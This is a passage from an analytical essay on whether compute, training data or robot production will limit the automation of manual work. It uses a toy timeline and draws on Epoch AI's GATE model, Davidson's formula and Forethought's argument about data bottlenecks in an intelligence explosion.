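The paper acknowledges that separating manual from cognitive tasks could matter a lot, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. It says it did not separate them because nobody had good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or of how robots would perform them. It also warns that leaving out data could make the forecasts too optimistic, especially for tasks that require physical experience. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI says the results assume that AI improves only through more computation and better algorithms,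 and are not its own predictions.

### One timeline under three explanations

Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks in year 0, and effective compute grows by half a power of ten a year. If dexterity needs nothing special, AI can do everything in year 8. Each explanation of robots' lag changes that date in a different way:

- If dexterity needs 1,000 times more compute than the hardest office work, the distance grows from four powers of ten to seven, and manual work becomes automatable in year 14.
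- If policies need 200 million hours of varied recordings and people make 10 million hours a year, the recordings take until year 20.
- If manual work requires 120 million robots with better hands and factories build 10 million a year, the last robot arrives in year 12.

Robots can take over the work only when there is enough compute, data and robot bodies, so the date depends on the slowest of the three. The table shows how the date changes if one of them speeds up.

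| What limits manual work | On current trends | Compute grows twice as fast | People record twice as much | Factories build twice as many robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | Year 8 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 8 |
| Compute | Year 14 | Year 7 | Year 14 | Year 14 |
| Data | Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
| Hardware | Year 12 | Year 12 | Year 12 | Year 8 |

In the last row, twice as many factories would finish the robots in year 6, but the policies to run them wouldn't be ready until year 8.

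The numbers of hours and robots are invented. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts production of robot arms at about 570,000 a year, after slow growth since the 1990s. At that rate, making 120 million would take 210 years. But manufacturers make simpler robots in much larger numbers, including about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners.

A single date for automating all tasks also hides how much could be automated earlier. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, a post on LessWrong, classifies the work needed to run heavy industry. About 33% requires movement and manual dexterity, 6% is operating vehicles and other machines, and 8% is inspecting things or reading instruments. A remote worker could do most of the rest, and some of it would no longer be needed. About half of the manual work takes place in factories, where it is easiest to automate, so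 even the manual third wouldn't all be automated at the same time.

If the whole economy had the same split and data were the limit, AI could do two-thirds of all work in year 8 and the rest by year 20. Under Davidson's formula, automating two-thirds of tasks would make the economy 3 to 27 times as large. The lower figure assumes that displaced workers move into the remaining jobs, which here would be manual, and the higher one also assumes almost unlimited AI labour. So the economy could change enormously despite a long delay in robotics. The gains would be smaller if office workers couldn't learn manual trades, which *GATE* can also simulate.

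### Why extra compute is a poor substitute for missing data

A forecaster with a compute-only model might represent the data shortage by raising the compute requirement for dexterity. To get year 20, they would have to widen the distance from four powers of ten to ten, as if dexterity needed a million times more compute. The date would be right only while current trends continued. If compute began to grow twice as fast, the model would predict year 10, although the recordings would still take until year 20. If people recorded twice as much instead, the model would still predict year 20, although robots would be ready in year 10.

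The model would also overestimate how much AI research helps. Davidson finds that automating research and production makes the transition about 2.5 times as fast. Applying that speedup to the widened distance would bring year 20 forward to year 8. But faster chips and cheaper training don't speed up the collection of human demonstrations, such as recordings of people folding towels.

Sometimes extra compute can't replace data. The first section's hypothetical policy had an error floor of 0.10 and a data term of 0.20, so even a network of unlimited size would leave an error of 0.30. A job that requires an error of 0.25 would need more data, and four times as many recordings would be enough. The RoboJEPA results are a less extreme real example, since extra compute would barely reduce the prediction error without new recordings. This is also a problem for a single FLOP-data gap, because compute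 and data can replace each other only up to a point.

The mistake matters most in models that also calculate investment. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its current level, because the expected returns from automating everything are so large. *GATE* doesn't include the option of spending that money on recordings. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so 10% is $10 trillion. At $14 an hour, the lowest price in the previous section, 200 million hours of human video or handheld-gripper data would cost $2.8 billion, or about 0.03% of that. The same number of hours of teleoperation at $140 an hour would cost $28 billion. If data is the limit, spending billions on recordings could bring the date forward much more than spending trillions on chips, as long as companies could find enough people and robots.

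### Could better algorithms remove the shortage?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that forecasters shouldn't assume future AI will need as much data as today's. Once AI matches people at AI research, it could improve its own algorithms at an accelerating rate without many more chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. People show that it's possible to learn a job from little experience, and Forethought expects the explosion to produce AI that needs as little as a person does, or less.

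Forethought argues that an algorithm developed on digital tasks could also work on physical ones, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. The algorithm behind AlphaZero works for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, a network design invented for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. AI companies could also test each new algorithm on a few physical tasks while developing it.

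AI systems would still need examples of each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. In competitive industries, it expects AI to learn most work within a year of an intelligence explosion. Data problems would slow the explosion, but Forethought would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

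This argument gives good reason to doubt that today's demand for data is permanent, because a better learning algorithm shrinks the data term in the scaling formula without any new recordings. The proposed amount of recording also looks feasible. At 40 hours a week, 1,000 people would record about 700,000 hours of one job in four months, more than the half-million hours used to train GEN-1. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people, less than twice as many as JD.com hopes to involve. They would produce 700 million hours, not far short of Goldberg's 877 million.

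Manual work is a harder test, because video doesn't record how hard someone pushes. The robot has to learn that by practising, which takes real time however fast the AI runs. Suppose AI researchers test each new algorithm for two hours on real robots, about as long as the Ethernet practice took, and need each result before designing the next version. A thousand rounds would take 12 weeks. Extra robots would provide more data per round but wouldn't shorten the 12 weeks.

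Checking reliability is easier to speed up with more robots. The 300 trials needed to confirm a 99% success rate take 15 hours on one robot but only nine minutes on 100. Physical trials would therefore probably add months or perhaps a few years, which supports Forethought's view that they slow progress without stopping it. This estimate assumes the robots rarely break and something resets the objects between attempts. It also leaves out much of the coordination that slowed the coding agents in *ENPIRE*.

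One weakness of the argument is that the explosion has to happen first. Forethought accepts that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. It is also unsure whether training from scratch will ever need as little data as a person does, because nobody knows how much more data-efficient language models have become. It therefore also relies on other routes, such as synthetic data and learning from examples in the model's input, which GEN-1.5 does after months of pretraining on physical data.

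Automating physical work takes robots as well as a capable AI. Davidson counts a task as automatable only when there are enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it. Each copy that does office work needs only computer time, but each one that does plumbing also needs a robot. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* argues that AI able to do all remote work could probably also operate robots, since people already do so remotely, and could help design better ones. But the series estimates that building enough robots would take several years. If so, robots might learn most manual jobs within a year of the explosion, as Forethought expects, but there would be too few robots to take over most of those jobs that quickly.

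The post's author guesses that today's machines could do all but a few percent of industrial tasks with such an AI in control. The hardest tasks include routing floppy cables and working by feel in places nobody can see. People could keep doing those jobs while factories built more robots. If automation cut the labour needed for construction to a tenth, for example, the existing workforce could support ten times as much building. The guess is uncertain because the author didn't assess the construction tasks one by one.

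### A sudden gain

A data shortage could also make progress abrupt. In the toy timeline, developers have enough compute for dexterity in year 8 but not enough recordings until year 20. By then, they have a million times more compute than dexterity needs, so they can train a dexterous policy without waiting for more chips. The 100-fold gap that Epoch AI found between robot models and frontier models suggests that a smaller surplus already exists.

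A better learning algorithm could bring the gain much earlier. Suppose researchers discover one in year 10 that needs a tenth as much data. The requirement falls from 200 million hours to 20 million, and people have already recorded 100 million. Robots that seemed ten years away would be ready after one training run. The forecaster who had entered the data shortage as extra compute would treat the discovery as worth a factor of ten in compute and move the date only from year 20 to year 18.

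The scaling results so far suggest a smoother path, because success rose steadily as Xiaomi and *EgoScale* added data. Demand for robots could still jump once they are reliable enough to be worth buying. But if manufacturers wait for working policies before they expand, a breakthrough in year 10 would only start production, and at 10 million robots a year, the toy economy wouldn't have all 120 million until year 22.
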